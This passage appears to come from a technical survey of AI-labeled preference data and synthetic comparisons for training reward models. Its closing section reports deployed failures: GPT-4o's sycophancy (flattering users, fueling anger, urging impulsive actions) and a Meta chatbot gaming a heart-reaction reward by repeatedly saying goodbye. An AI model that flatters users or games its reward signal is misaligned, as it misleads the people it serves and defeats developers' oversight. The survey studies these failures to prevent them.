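Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries. People preferred the policy trained with this reward model to the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy based on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that AI labels might help more if they greatly outnumbered the human ones, or if training used AI labels first and human labels afterward.

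Human labels can also guide the AI labeler. In Skywork-Reward-V2, filtering by AI judges alone added only 0.1 points, but Liu and colleagues got better results by showing the judges similar human-labeled pairs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, two examples raised agreement with people on harmlessness from 69% to 72%, but examples didn't help with summaries or helpfulness. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues used a fixed set of examples, while Liu and colleagues retrieved new ones for each pair.

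Another option is routing, which sends some pairs to people and the rest to an AI labeler. It saves money only if the developer can tell which AI labels are unreliable. A verdict that changes when the responses are swapped suggests an unreliable label, but an AI labeler that always favors confident answers will give the same wrong verdict in both orders. The developer therefore also needs some human labels on pairs where the AI labeler seems certain.

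A statistical correction uses human labels to estimate the AI labeler's bias:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labeled pairs + average of (loss with the human label − loss with the AI label) on pairs that have both

Suppose the AI labeler chooses the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People label a random 1,000 of them and choose the longer response in 60%, compared with 70% for the AI labeler on the same 1,000. The correction removes this 10-point difference. If people and the AI labeler disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1.5 points. A thousand human labels are therefore plenty to correct a bias as general as a preference for longer responses, but not one that affects a rare kind of response.

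*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to human and AI labels for responses from different sources. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a similar correction by training image generators. The correction improved on uncorrected AI labels, especially where those labels differed most from human preferences. It was also competitive with training on human labels alone, while using far fewer of them. These results may not hold for language models.

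### Self-preference

If an AI labeler favors its own writing, the reward model can learn to do the same. UltraFeedback has this risk because GPT-4, the labeler, was also one of the 17 models that wrote answers. For roughly one prompt in four, GPT-4 graded its own answer against three others.

An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the others did. Removing the grading criteria didn't weaken this bias, and it was slightly larger when the models' names were hidden.

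Other evidence is less consistent. *UDA* (2025) found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, so some models underrate their own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that judges favored answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that did find this bias, including some that adjusted for quality. A developer would have to measure the bias of the particular labeler they use.

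### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a policy that learned from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. They then compared these copies, or students, in pairs, using the two models that had taught them as judges. The leakage score takes a judge's win rate for its own student, subtracts the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and divides the result by that average. If one judge gives its student 60% and the other judge gives the same student 40%, the score is 10/50, or 20%.

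The next table shows scores for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the training data related to the judge.

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
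| The judge only labeled pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |

The effect was much smaller when the judge only labeled pairs than when it wrote the responses. The score was 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%. Even that may be partly noise, because a variant that gave the student a few example responses without training it scored −2.7%. However, long reinforcement learning against an AI-labeled reward model could push a policy further toward the labeler's preferences than one round of DPO, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

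Leakage also depends on the models. Between the students of GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%, perhaps because those two judges have similar tastes.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Yet the judges could identify their own students' responses no better than chance. Telling a judge to be fair didn't help in a separate test on human-labeled pairs, but calibrating its scores on held-out examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

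### Errors that judges share

Using several unrelated AI judges should reduce self-preference, but it can't remove an error that they all make. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the grades of five judges from different developers with those of three people, on the same answers in eight Indian languages. On language quality, the judges' grades correlated with each other about as well as people's did (both about 0.36), but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.21. The pattern was similar for hallucinations (made-up content). Judges agreed with people much more on whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, where the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, compared with 0.47 between people.

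High agreement between AI judges therefore doesn't show that their labels match human preferences. The next table shows how much averaging the judges' grades improves their correlation with the average grade of two people. The correlations are converted from the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges, projected | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
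| Checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Language quality | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize that no number of these judges would match one person on the last two criteria. But the shortfall is small, and five AI labels may still cost less than one human label. The more serious limit is that the improvement nearly stops after five judges. Adding people should help for longer if their errors are more independent. The results come from languages where models had less training data than in English, so the shared errors may be smaller in other languages.

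Fine-tuning on human labels didn't correct the direction of the errors. In a related test on health advice, fine-tuning made three AI judges spread their grades as widely as people do, but barely changed which answers they graded highly.

### When a similar model judges the policy

If the same model labels the training pairs and evaluates the policy, its biases raise both the reward and the final score. Cui and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They used PPO to train a policy with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and human data. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of older OpenAI models, and then Claude 3 and a panel of three people judged 266 of the same comparisons. The table shows the policy's win rates.

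| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

The policy's average win rate was only 3 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge than with human judges, because two larger differences nearly cancel. The win rate under GPT-4 was 15 points higher than under human judges on UltraChat and 11 points lower on Evol-Instruct. These differences are imprecise because each test had fewer than 100 comparisons. Claude 3 had labeled none of the training data but favored the policy even more than GPT-4 did, so a judge from another developer is no substitute for people.

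AI and human judgments agree more closely in more recent results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained version in 63% of cases and the original in 13%, while people preferred the trained version in 51% and the original in 9%. People declared more ties, but when ties are excluded, the trained version won 83% of the time with AI judges and 85% with people. The test was small and the annotators weren't experts.

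That experiment didn't compare AI labels with human ones. The most direct comparison for language models is still the one by Lee and colleagues from 2023. People evaluated its policies, so a bias shared by the labeler and an AI judge can't explain the tie between AI and human labels. But it covered short summaries and chat replies from small models, and the result may not hold for long technical answers, where both people and AI judges find errors harder to spot.

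## Experiments with generated comparisons

An AI labeler has to judge whatever two responses it receives, and many pairs are too close in quality to judge reliably. Developers can avoid such pairs by choosing or writing the two responses so that one is very probably better. To do this without people, they need either a rough reward model or a language model that can write a bad answer on purpose.

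### The best and worst of 64 responses

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used one reward model to produce training data for the next. This is a form of self-training, in which a teacher model trained on a small labeled set labels new examples and a student model trains on both. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The teacher trains on human comparisons.
2. The policy writes 64 responses to a prompt that has no labels.
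3. The teacher picks the best and the worst of the 64.
4. These two responses become a new preference pair, with the best one as the chosen response.
5. The student reward model trains on human and generated pairs in equal numbers.

The teacher compares two responses side by side, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately. Comparing every pair among the 64 responses would take 2,016 judgments per prompt, so Pace and colleagues ran a knockout tournament instead. After 32 random matches, the tournament matches winners with winners and losers with losers, for a total of 94 judgments. The student is an ordinary scalar reward model because PPO requires a score for each response.

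One optional filter drops pairs when the teacher isn't confident enough that the chosen response is better, and another drops pairs that the policy was unlikely to generate.

### A guarantee for the labels

Pace and colleagues proved that the labels are probably right if the teacher is accurate enough. If the teacher's estimate of the probability that one response is preferred to another is within ε of the true probability for every possible pair, then as N grows without limit, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that is at least 90%. For an ordinary pair that the teacher rates at 60%, the same error bound guarantees only a 55% chance that the label is right.

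The proof is short. Take any pair (A, B) that the policy could write. With unlimited samples, A and B are both among the candidates, so the teacher must rate the selected pair at least as highly as (A, B). Therefore

P(best, worst) ≥ T(best, worst) − ε ≥ T(A, B) − ε ≥ P(A, B) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the selection. If P(A, B) = 1 for some pair, the right-hand side becomes 1 − 2ε.

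That last condition can fail. If the policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, and people split 80 to 20 on even the clearest pair, the guarantee drops to 0.8 − 2ε. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference is never certain, although it comes close when the score gap is large.

The error bound is a bigger problem, because it must hold for every pair, not just on average. If the teacher misorders a single pair on which everyone agrees, ε is above 0.5 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The teachers in these experiments agreed with only 67 to 73% of human labels. Some of the mismatches reflect disagreement between people, but surely not all of them.

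Picking the extremes also tends to select the responses that the teacher misjudges most. Suppose the teacher is nearly perfect but greatly overrates one kind of bad response, which the policy writes once in 1,000 samples. A set of 64 responses has a 6% chance of including one, and a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A larger N then makes the labels worse, just as increasing N in best-of-N sampling eventually lowered the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case.

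The case for N = 64 therefore rests on experiments. Pace and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 as the judge, the generated labels kept becoming more accurate as N increased up to 64. They ended up more accurate than the human labels that annotators had been most confident about.

### Results and the comparison with human data

Pace and colleagues trained the teacher on half of a human dataset and took the prompts for the generated pairs from the other half. The table shows their results for summaries of Reddit posts, with reward models and policies of 11 billion parameters. Each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries. The last column shows how often a separate rating model trained on held-out human labels preferred that pick to a single ordinary summary.

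| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two random responses per prompt | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best and random responses | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best and worst responses | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Naive self-training, in which the teacher labels pairs of random responses, was slightly harmful because the teacher's mistakes on responses of similar quality entered the training data. Pairing the best response with a random one lowered accuracy on the old human-labeled pairs but raised the win rate, another sign that this accuracy is a poor guide to the win rate.

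Some of the accuracy gain came from the teacher's design. The side-by-side teacher was 72.5% accurate, the same as the student, so the student may just have matched a better kind of model. Gains were smaller when the teacher was a scalar model.

Pace and colleagues compared generated pairs with the unused half of the human labels and found that the generated pairs helped at least as much as an equal amount of extra human data. Doubling the human data usually adds about 1 point of accuracy, while the generated pairs added up to 2.3. GPT-4 also preferred summaries from a policy trained with generated pairs to those from a policy trained with all the human data.

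However, the human pairs contained responses from other models, while the generated pairs came from the policy, so the comparison changes the responses as well as the labels. Pace and colleagues didn't try having people label fresh pairs from the policy, which would be a fairer test.

Both filters improved results further, whereas Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering human labels by confidence made reward models worse. When two responses are close, a person's choice can still add new information for the reward model, but the teacher's choice is mostly noise.

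The benefit depended on the teacher and was smaller for Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the teacher was only 67% accurate. The method worked about as well when the initial labels came from an AI labeler instead of humans, which makes the whole process synthetic.

Pace and colleagues then repeated the process, sampling from the newly trained policy and using the latest reward model as the teacher. The win rate of the reward model's picks kept rising, but the accuracy gains on human pairs shrank. They attribute this to the reward model specializing in the policy's current responses, which is what RLHF needs. A gradual drift away from human preferences could produce similar results, and a rater that is about 71% accurate might miss it.

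### Why self-training can work, and what it amplifies

The generated labels depend only on the human comparisons, the pretrained models and the policy's samples, so they contain no new human judgments. Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes the best possible use of the existing labels, so in that theory self-training would not help. It can help in practice because ordinary training uses labels imperfectly.

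For example, a reward model may have learned from human pairs to penalize invented facts, but do so unreliably when they appear in the policy's own phrasing. The worst of 64 responses is often so obviously bad that the teacher still scores it low. Training on a pair that includes it then extends the penalty to text like the policy's. The generated responses were orders of magnitude more likely under the policy than the human-labeled ones, so they had the same advantage as Razin and colleagues' on-policy pairs.

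Choosing extremes also amplifies the teacher's biases. Suppose that response lengths and the teacher's scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. Given two random responses, the teacher scores the longer one higher 60% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 64 responses is longer than the lowest-scoring one about 85% of the time. A student could predict most of these labels from length alone, and the confidence filter wouldn't remove these pairs, because the teacher assigns them high confidence. Mixing in an equal number of human pairs dilutes the bias, but if the student becomes the next teacher, the next round starts from a more biased model.

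A large N also narrows the range of comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derived what a reward model learns when the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is a separate random sample. If u is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y, and no single response is very likely, their formula reduces to

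r(y) ≈ (N − 1) × log u + constant

The scores put responses in the right order, but the gaps between them depend on how y ranks among the policy's responses rather than on how good y is. A response at the 90th percentile should score 1.8 points above the median response with N = 4, and 37 points above it with N = 64. No real reward model would reach a gap of 37, but training pushes the gap in that direction.

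Large gaps in quality make the order easier to learn from few pairs. But when each pair contains the best and worst responses, nearly every comparison is between an excellent response and a terrible one. The reward model is trained on few comparisons between good and very good responses, which it must tell apart once the policy has improved. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main cost.

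They tested this with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labels from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the N = 2 setup needed only half as many generated responses. Results were broadly similar with responses from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models. In a separate test on artificial data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points, but in the language model experiments a large N never did worse than a small one.

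The Skywork model defined the right answers in these tests, so its labels contained no errors. With a labeler that makes mistakes, a large N also helps by avoiding pairs of similar quality, but it may also amplify bias. The advice to use a small N when labels are cheap thus applies only if the labeler is reliable.

Repeated rounds could narrow the data further, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike and each new round of pairs comes entirely from that policy. The likelihood filter also removes unusual responses. In Pace and colleagues' method, the human pairs are then the only source of responses that the policy no longer produces.

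### Agreement in place of labels

Researchers have tried to train generative reward models without human labels by treating each model's own majority verdict as the right answer. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) describes earlier attempts as fragile, because the models soon overfit to their own wrong labels.

Their remedy is to use labels from earlier rounds when labeling each pair. The model judges the pair eight times, and the method averages the verdicts, counting each as +1 or −1. It then adds the average label from earlier rounds and takes the sign of the sum as the new label, skipping the pair if the sum is zero. Judgments that match the label earn a reward, with a small bonus if their critiques resemble the others.

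| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on labeled data | 72.5 |
| Majority vote, no labels | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM, no labels | 73.5 |

ConsistRM slightly outperformed reinforcement learning on labeled data. The model also became less sensitive to the order of the two responses, so part of the gain may come from more consistent use of its existing knowledge.

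Consistency does not protect against an error that the model makes every time, and the memory can even preserve such errors. If the initial model labels A as better, that label counts as +1, and a unanimous vote for B in the next round only brings the sum to zero. Training made only four passes over the data, so the initial model's labels had a lot of influence throughout.

### Contrasting prompts

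A developer without a usable reward model can instead ask a language model for a good response and a bad one. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) made two copies of each prompt and added a short description to each, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. It automatically labeled the response to the first copy as the chosen one. It kept the two copies almost identical so that the responses would differ mainly in harmlessness.

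They generated pairs with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by PPO. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred this policy to two alternatives. The first was trained on ordinary pairs labeled by an AI, and the second on the contrasting pairs, labeled by an AI judge that ignored which prompt had produced which response.

| Task | Against ordinary AI-labeled pairs, 7B | The same, 30B | Against relabeled contrasting pairs, 7B | The same, 30B |
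|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model was much better at writing a bad response on request than at recognizing one. Its AI labels for harmlessness produced a reward model that agreed with people only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. Contrasting prompts raised this to 52%, barely better than chance. At 30 billion parameters, the model could judge responses competently and the advantage of contrasting prompts mostly disappeared, although human raters still found the RLCD policy at least as good on every task.

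Contrasting prompts fail when the model doesn't follow them. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that random sampling and limited understanding of instructions can make the supposedly better response the worse one, so it adds a score for how much better each response really is. The bad responses may also be unlike anything the policy would write without such a prompt, so the reward model gets little training on the policy's real mistakes.

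### Rewriting a response to be better or worse

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed only one of the two responses. A language model answers the prompt normally, and the developer decides at random whether the second response should be better or worse. The model then rewrites its answer accordingly, guided by a list of qualities such as accuracy and coverage. An AI judge can check the pairs and discard doubtful ones.

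Shen and colleagues compared this method with the others by adding each kind of generated pair to existing preference data. The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on Gemini Nano-2, a small Google model.

| Training data | Long answers to questions | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 67.6% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| With AI-labeled pairs | 65.2% | 89.1% | 79.7% |
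| With West-of-N pairs | 65.6% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| With RLCD pairs | 66.8% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| With RMBoost pairs | 68.4% | 94.1% | 82.8% |

This is also an independent test of West-of-N, with much less favorable results than Pace and colleagues' own. The West-of-N pairs lowered accuracy on all three datasets, and helped only sometimes with other reward models. But the responses came from the much larger PaLM 2-L rather than from a policy that would later train on the rewards, so the method lost one of its main advantages. Accuracy on existing pairs also doesn't measure all of the method's benefit, as Pace and colleagues' best-of-64 results showed.

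The list of qualities was essential to RMBoost. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with a general request for a good or bad response, accuracy on long answers with the smaller Gemini Nano-1 fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with no generated pairs. Skipping the AI judge's check lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

RMBoost therefore depends on the developer knowing which qualities matter, because it doesn't deliberately generate examples of a quality missing from the list. The method also used about 30% more tokens than RLCD. The better response in each pair tended to be longer, although the lengths of these responses were closer to those in real data than RLCD's were. In the experiments with Gemini Nano models, generated pairs alone never worked as well as the existing data, so they are better as a supplement than a replacement.

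### Removing the influence of irrelevant features

Generated comparisons can also teach a reward model what to ignore. *RRM* creates these comparisons without generating new text. It takes a prompt with its two responses and adds four responses from two other prompts. It labels both of the prompt's own responses as better than each added one, which gives eight pairs, and labels the added responses as ties with one another, which gives six more.

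The new pairs weaken the link between being chosen and any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of the original pairs but in only about half of the new ones, adding eight new pairs with a winner for each original pair lowers the overall share to about 51%. The same happens with bold text, bullet points or stock openings, even if the developer has never noticed them. Because most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, the final dataset kept only those that an ordinary reward model predicted badly.

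The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO on the reward model's choices wrote answers that were 29% shorter, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the correction, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The tie labels made little difference to either policy result.

In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. An ordinary reward model then favored responses with this opening, while the new one was less affected. However, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A borrowed response is nearly always off topic, so these pairs teach the reward model to check relevance but not whether a relevant answer is correct.

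In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to add that missing lesson with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to improve or damage just one of them. If the rewrite changes factual accuracy, for instance, the more accurate version becomes the chosen response.

Such edits often change other features too. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which works like a 50% preference for each. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, this trains the reward model to ignore their other differences.

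The table compares the methods on RewardBench, using side-by-side reward models based on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Borrowed responses | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

In this replication, borrowed responses helped less on average than in *RRM*'s experiment, and they lowered accuracy on safety instead of reasoning. Crome did better in both areas and was more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant code added. But for two of the three base models, scalar reward models trained with Crome were 1 to 3 points worse on harder chat questions than those trained with borrowed responses.

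Crome's performance also depends on the model that writes the edits. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average fell from 87.8 to 85.2, still above the alternatives. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions a tie. This worked less well on RewardBench, perhaps because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong.

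### Recognizing which model wrote a response

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids quality judgments almost entirely by pretraining reward models to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. The method, POLAR, samples responses A₁ and A₂ from one model and B from another, all for the same prompt. The reward model reads two responses at a time and learns to score (A₁, A₂) higher than (A₁, B), using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The labels can't be wrong, because they record only which model wrote each response.

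A short second stage introduces human preferences. People rank three responses, and the reward model learns that the second-best is more similar to the best than the worst is. During reinforcement learning, it scores each response by its similarity to a reference answer of the kind the developer wants.

To separate the contributions, Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct with several versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

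| Training of the policy | Average on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 56.4 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 59.7 |
| PPO, reward model with reference answers, no pretraining | 60.8 |
| PPO, full POLAR | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 2.4 points and access to reference answers added 1.1. Imitating the same reference answers did not improve the policy, so the gain must have come from how the reward model used them. POLAR also raised a Llama-3.1-8B policy from 47.4 to 56.3, while the 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on forum votes raised it to only 49.6. POLAR had an advantage in that comparison, because the larger reward model had no reference answers during PPO.

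Preference accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well a reward model trains a policy. Reward models without POLAR's pretraining were competitive at ranking responses but much worse for training policies. POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters ranked responses about equally well, yet the Llama policy scored 3.6 points higher when trained with the larger one.

Across models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining loss also fell steadily, by about 9% for each tenfold increase in size. This suggests that pretraining could continue to improve with scale, but the loss measures how well the reward model tells policies apart, not how well it judges quality.

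POLAR's main limitation is that it needs a reference answer, written by people or a strong model, for every training prompt. Similarity to that reference is also an imperfect substitute for quality. An equally good answer that takes a different approach, or one that improves on the reference, could score lower than a close imitation.

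## What developers report from deployed systems

Chatbot users also produce preference data when they mark responses with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting model within days.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

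The new version, which reached all users on April 25, was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

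OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.5 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 1 point higher on the user feedback reward. If user feedback has a weight of 0.3, the candid response wins by 0.2. Raising the weight to 0.6 makes the flattering response win by 0.1, even though both reward models are as accurate as before. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty divides the odds of flattery over candor by about 7 at the first weight and multiplies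 them by about 2.7 at the second.

The extra data made the policy worse because a thumbs-up records that a user liked a response, not that the response was true or good for them. Collecting more of these reactions would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of what users like, including being agreed with.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users. They preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This made them a poor check on the new reward, because the tests and the reward both favored whatever users liked.

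The only warning came from people who tried the model before release, some of whom said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI followed the A/B results despite the testers' concerns.

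Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring a version from March, which took about 24 hours. It didn't go back further because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The March version was also too sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman had publicly acknowledged, so the new reward signal can't have caused all of the sycophancy.

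The thumbs data may not explain all of the April increase. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second adds that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself. The failure certainly happened, in a product with 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the role of the thumbs data is a well-informed diagnosis and not a measured effect.

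OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when A/B results look good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live figures are more convincing, because a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a similar test. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways too, but the result fits the diagnosis that OpenAI's earlier reward signals had missed sycophancy.

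### A live test of one reward signal

Unlike OpenAI's accounts, Meta's includes a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. About 1 response in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

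| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and training responses that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight on the heart reward, it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on this reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

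The result looks worse in absolute terms. Per million responses, the highest weight added about 280 hearts and 21,000 responses containing "bye". Some of the extra hearts probably came from the policy's more cheerful tone, so the goodbyes may have brought in fewer than 280.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, the heart reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions in live tests. Although it predicted reactions well for those versions, it was a poor target for a policy that optimized for it. Even the scores in the helpfulness column need some caution, because they come from a reward model and not from people.

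### A reward model that preferred a less engaging version

A second Meta team had a similar problem with a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, measured by how many people used the characters (breadth) and how much those people used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both in week-long A/B tests.

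Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50 to 65% for the successful versions. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and breadth barely changed. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of cases. Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning sign. They also keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%.

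This is overoptimization in a live product, with real user behavior in place of a simulated annotator. But the 65% limit is based on a single failure, and the three later versions that stayed within it differed from version 12 in other ways. For example, version 12 used far more emojis, which Nie and colleagues corrected by adjusting their annotation guidelines and data. Emojis can't be the whole explanation, since version 11 also used many and raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

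Engagement is itself a proxy. The sycophantic GPT-4o brought users back more often in its A/B test, so it might well have passed Meta's.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the conversation. In a small study, both largely agreed with the preference reward model about which versions were better. The team still decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12 and partly because of several biases:

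- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they do give one to the final answer. The model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Many reactions come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to favor flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation get a much higher share of positive reactions, so the model can recognize the kind of conversation instead of judging the response.

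They now use these predictions only to help choose among several sampled responses, and the policy then learns to imitate the chosen ones.

Some unwanted behaviors have causes other than the reward model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the reward couldn't depend on emojis. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

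### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. The "Nerdy" personality, one of the personalities users could then choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

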